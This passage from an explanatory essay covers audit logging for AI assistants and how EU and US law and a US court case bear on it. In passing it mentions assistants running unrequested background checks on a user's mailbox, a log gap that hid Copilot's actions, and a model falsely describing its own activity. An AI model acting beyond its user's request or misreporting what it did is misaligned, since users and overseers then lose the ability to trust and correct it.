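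This is a convincing argument against storing text in the main log, but references can serve most of the same purposes. Nora can use "Message 88213" to open the letter, and a stranger would learn very little from it. If she has since deleted the letter, however, she can't use the number to find out what the assistant read. Recording the sender and subject line would solve this, but a subject line such as "Your test results" is also private. A personal log that only Nora can open should still include them, but in a company's log it is safer to record only the number.

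Even if the log never leaks, a company that introduced it to catch runaway agents might later use it to judge its staff. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of a person's work, information about the agent becomes information about the person. Nora's manager could learn from her questions to Copilot that she is worried about redundancy or has been reading the sick leave rules.

Access rules can reduce this danger. Workato, which sells automation software, advises customers to limit who can see conversation histories and to have a process for giving people their own records or deleting them. Chan and colleagues suggest using summary figures for most purposes, and identifiable records only for a compelling reason or with an outside adjudicator's approval. The log should also record who opened it, so that employees could see when somebody had looked through their entries. This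 would discourage people from browsing out of curiosity.

The software can delete an entry's text without breaking the hash chain if it builds the chain from a hash of each entry instead of the text itself. It then deletes the text and keeps the hash. Since short entries are easy to guess, it should add a secret random number to each entry before calculating the hash, and delete that number along with the text.

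Some companies prefer to have no log. Chan and colleagues note that several AI providers offer business customers little or no logging, and that Google's version kept records for only 72 hours. This protects trade secrets from the provider, and the customer can still keep its own log as evidence. Lawyers may object to that too. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave, which warns that a record of Copilot opening a file could lead the other side in a lawsuit to demand the file. A log could also help the company prove that Copilot never accessed a file.

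The last objection is that nobody will read the logs. CIAOPS's remark about administrators suggests that many of them don't, and the gap in Copilot's log supports the objection. Korman found the gap only because he was testing software that depended on the log. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier. If more customers had compared the log with what Copilot was doing, somebody might have drawn attention to the problem sooner.

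Entries that nobody has read can still settle a later dispute. Software can do the routine checking, for example by testing once a week whether a known action appears in the log, and can alert Nora to the few entries that need her attention.

### A log small enough for Nora

Nora does not need Purview. She needs one page in the assistant's app, with a short entry for each time it ran:

> On Wed 2 Dec at 03:00, the assistant ran a check in the background that you did not request. It searched your old mailbox (connected 14 Nov 2024), received 6 previews, opened 1 message and saved 1 note. It also tried to move 1 message, but the mail service blocked it. You approved nothing that night and got no notification.

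The page would name the assistant and its user, so the entry covers all eight questions. "1 message" and "1 note" should be links, and a button beside the mailbox should disconnect it. The program that runs the tools, not the language model, should write the entry.

An entry like this takes about 300 bytes, so even an assistant that ran every half hour would need only about 5 megabytes a year, as much as one or two photos. The vendor could easily keep two years of entries, and Nora should be able to delete any of them sooner. Her phone could save the latest hash each day, so she wouldn't need to understand hashes.

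The page would still depend on the vendor to record everything. Nora could check it if the mail service sent her a monthly count of the requests each connected assistant had made. If the assistant's log listed 40 requests for December and the mail service counted 43, she would know that three were missing and could ask both companies about them.

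## What law and official standards require

Almost no law requires a vendor to provide a page like Nora's. The EU will require automatic logs only for certain high-risk uses of AI, and not before December 2027. Rules on notice, consent and deception already apply to consumer assistants, although some of these rules are decades older than the software.

### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of this log: it must help identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after selling it, and let the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the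 person or organization that uses it professionally.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Authorities can demand the logs from a provider, but none of these articles gives people the right to read the logs of a system that used their data.

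Article 12 lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual log entries, such as inputs, outputs, times and tool calls, are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight, which those entries don't capture. This is plausible, since Nora could not tell from a bare tool call on whose authority the assistant searched her mailbox, but regulators need not accept it.

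The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July that year and postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The Commission had wanted to link the delay to how ready everyone was, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text has fixed dates.

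### Whether an ordinary assistant is covered

Even in 2028, the Act will probably not require logging for most personal and office assistants. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, gives job screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples. Finding a free hour in a calendar and searching an old mailbox are not on the list. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so an assistant does not become high-risk merely because it comes across a letter from a clinic.

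If Daniel in human resources has an agent rank job applicants, that use is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If the vendor sold the agent only as a general office assistant, Article 25 can make Daniel's company the provider because it changed the agent's purpose. The company would then owe the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. An agent that only checks whether each application includes a CV might be exempt because that is a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

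Draft guidelines may clarify which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published them in May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Either way, the Act exempts Nora's use at home from the deployer's duties because it is purely personal.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50 covers ordinary assistants, and the Omnibus did not change its start date. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Article 50 transparency duties have applied since August 2026. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

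Nora already knows that her assistant is software. The rule matters more to the people an assistant contacts, such as the man who went to Matt Robb's building in Toronto to buy a keyboard. If a similar sale took place in Dublin, the "Sent By Muse" label that Robb suggested would be an easy way to comply. The rule's requirements are less clear when an assistant drafts a message and a person reads and sends it.

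Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. It does not apply when an assistant only searches a mailbox, because the assistant is not interacting with anyone. When an assistant sends someone a message, the notice does not have to name the assistant's user or the permission the assistant used to send it.

### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whatever the level of risk. Most duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data. When Copilot reads mail at Nora's company, the controller is normally her employer. At home, Nora is exempt because her use is purely personal, but a vendor that supplies the means of processing the data is not. A vendor that schedules its own background checks is probably a controller for them, because it decided to run them.

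The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles, which include collecting no more data than necessary. The article does not require a log, but a vendor that cannot tell what its assistant read will struggle to show that the reading was necessary. For consumer assistants, this is the closest EU law comes to a general duty to keep records.

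Article 13 of the GDPR requires a data controller to tell people, when it collects data from them, what it will use the data for, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. NewCore found no statement in xAI's documentation that Grok Bot's proactive checks read connected apps. If the customer is in the EU, such an omission would be hard to reconcile with Article 13.

Nora also has a right of access under Article 15. The controller must normally answer within a month and give her a copy of her data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request from a man who was both a customer and an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S and wanted to know who had looked at his data. The court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted it, but not normally the names of employees who had followed the bank's instructions. By the same reasoning, Nora could ask a vendor when and why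 its assistant had searched her mailbox. This is an inference, because the case concerned human employees. The right would also be of little help if nobody had logged the assistant's searches.

#### People who consented to nothing

Suppose the assistant reads an email from Nora's sister about a diagnosis. The GDPR protects the sister's data even though she has no contract with the vendor and has agreed to nothing. The vendor would probably claim a legitimate interest in providing the service Nora wants, which must be weighed against the sister's interests. Because the email contains health data, the vendor also needs a further justification, such as the sister's explicit consent.

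The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considered a similar problem in 2020. Payment apps that read a customer's bank account also see the names of people who sent the customer money, whom the board called "silent parties". The board accepted that an app could process their data to provide the service the customer requested, but said it could not freely reuse the data for other purposes. For sensitive data, the board wanted a specific legal justification or technical measures to prevent the processing.

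A strict reading would make it hard to offer any assistant that works with email, since nobody can get consent from everyone who has ever emailed them. Spam filters and search tools have processed other people's messages for decades. The sister sent the message for Nora to read, and letting Nora's software find it again seems a small step beyond that. Copying it to a vendor's server during a check Nora never requested is harder to defend.

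Article 14 requires the controller to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else, usually within a month. If that would take disproportionate effort, the controller may publish the information instead. In practice, the sister's notice is likely to be a privacy policy on a website she has no reason to visit.

### Consent to read data on a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires anyone who wants to read information stored on a person's device to get that person's informed consent, even if the information is not personal. The rule applies beyond browsers, though people know it mainly from cookie banners. In 2024 guidance, the European Data Protection Board took the view that it can apply when a company's software sends information from a device back to the company.

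An app that copies a Messages database from a Mac to the vendor's servers would therefore need the user's consent, unless reading the database is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. If Nora asks what her sister wrote, the exception should apply. If the app checks her messages without being asked, the vendor could argue that she requested this by signing up for a proactive assistant. That argument is reasonable if she switched the feature on after a clear explanation, but very weak if she had refused it four times.

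Valid consent depends partly on what the vendor told Nora about its purposes, so Apple's approval screen for Full Disk Access is not enough to establish it. The screen applies a private company's rule about what an app may open.

Article 5(3) has a large gap for assistants that work in the cloud. When Grok Bot requests Nora's calendar from Google's servers, it reads nothing from her device, so the rule does not apply to that request, though the GDPR still does. The directive also requires consent only from the device's user or subscriber, so it gives Nora's sister no say.

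### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. One of its clearest logging duties comes from the security rule under HIPAA, the federal law on health data. Healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them must have ways to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. They must also give each user a unique name or number, which is a good reason to give an assistant its own account.

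If Nora's clinic were in the United States and used an assistant to write her letter, the clinic would have to record activity in the system that held her data. Once the letter is in her own mailbox, HIPAA ordinarily does not cover an assistant she connects to that mailbox, because the assistant's vendor works for her, not for the clinic.

#### Deception

Consumer assistants fall under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2017 the television maker Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and New Jersey. They alleged that its televisions had a setting called "Smart Interactivity" that recorded what people watched, and that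 Vizio did not explain this in the setting.

A background check hidden behind a vague label such as "proactive help" could raise the same objection. It is less clear whether a model's false answer about its own activity would count as a deceptive statement by its maker. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead, but the company could point to accurate documentation or a warning that the model makes mistakes. Section 5 does not require a log, and consumers cannot sue under it.

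Users can sue under other laws. On 27 November 2026 two Californians filed a proposed class action against the AI company Perplexity over its browser, Comet. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, they allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history, even when they did not open its AI assistant. They are suing under federal and Californian privacy law, and no court has ruled on their claims. Federal wiretap law would give Nora's sister little protection, since it generally allows interception if one party to the message consents.

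#### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has begun to study how organizations should identify and authorize agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, sets out the project. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST aims to test existing products in its laboratories and publish a practical guide for organizations.

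The paper covers authorization, prompt injection, auditing, and non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence that makes an action hard to deny later. The paper is not binding, but NIST received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). One respondent, Project Navi, proposed separating an untrusted agent from the program that carries out privileged actions, with a broker between them. NIST's project concerns companies, so it would help Nora at home only if vendors used the same methods in their consumer products.

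### When the website objects

These rules all concern the assistant's duties to people. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission is enough when a website's operator does not want the assistant on the site.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to a letter from Amazon (2025), Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms. But Amazon detected Comet's assistant there in August 2025. Comet did not send an identifier that would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

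Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a site could revoke a company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon, finding strong evidence that it entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

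#### The appeal

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depends on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

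Perplexity argued that it had therefore never entered Amazon's computers. It compared Comet to Apple's browser Safari, which can fill in a customer's address on a shop's website without anyone treating Apple as a visitor to the site. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to click, whereas Perplexity's servers direct an assistant that acts on its own.

The court agreed with Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the customer is the one who enters Amazon's site, using the assistant as a tool. He also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since none of the security risks its expert described involved Amazon's own site.

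Smith limited the ruling to the record before the court and left open whether Perplexity might control the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gains entry. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, as MLex (2026) reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

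#### The current stage

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Meta's agent, Muse, complaining that it does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords.

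The judge dismissed part of the amended suit on 1 December but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). This decision does not settle whether those claims are right. If the mobile version contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the August ruling may not protect it.

The same doubt applies to Muse and Grok Bot, which can browse from virtual machines in the cloud. When they do, a computer run by the vendor or its partner contacts the shop. This arrangement looks more like the one in *Power Ventures* than like Comet running on a customer's laptop. Nora's permission may therefore count for less with these cloud assistants, which are the most likely to act while she is asleep.

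Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Perplexity sells the agent, and The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's complaint that agents "don’t have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon sells that advertising and launched its own agents in 2025. Its demand that other companies' agents identify themselves is still reasonable, if only to keep its records accurate. Nora's permission lets the assistant act for her but does not oblige a shop to deal with the assistant.

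### The rules compared

The last column gives the position at the end of 2026 for an assistant that somebody uses at home.

| Rule | Notice or record | Who owes it | To whom | Does it bind a consumer assistant today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Mainly authorities | No; from December 2027 at the earliest, and only for high-risk uses |
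| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that a person is dealing with AI | The provider | People who interact with the assistant | Yes, in the EU, but not for silent reading |
| GDPR, Article 5(2) | Proof of compliance, with no set form of log | The controller, often the vendor | Regulators | Yes, in the EU |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of what data the controller uses and why | The controller | The user and people in the user's messages | Yes, in the EU, with exceptions for people in the messages |
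| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of the data and details of its use, on request | The controller | Anyone whose data it holds | Yes, in the EU |
| ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) | Information and consent before reading from a device | Whoever reads the data | The device's user or subscriber | Yes, in the EU, but not for data fetched from another company's server |
| HIPAA audit controls | A record of activity in systems with health data | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Regulators | No, unless the assistant works for one of them |
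| FTC Act, Section 5 | No misleading statements or omissions | The vendor | Consumers | Yes, in the US, but it requires no log |
| NIST's agent identity project | Nothing yet | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| A website's terms of service | Whatever the site demands, such as no unauthorized agents | The account holder, and perhaps the vendor | The website | Generally yes for the account holder; the vendor's position is in dispute |
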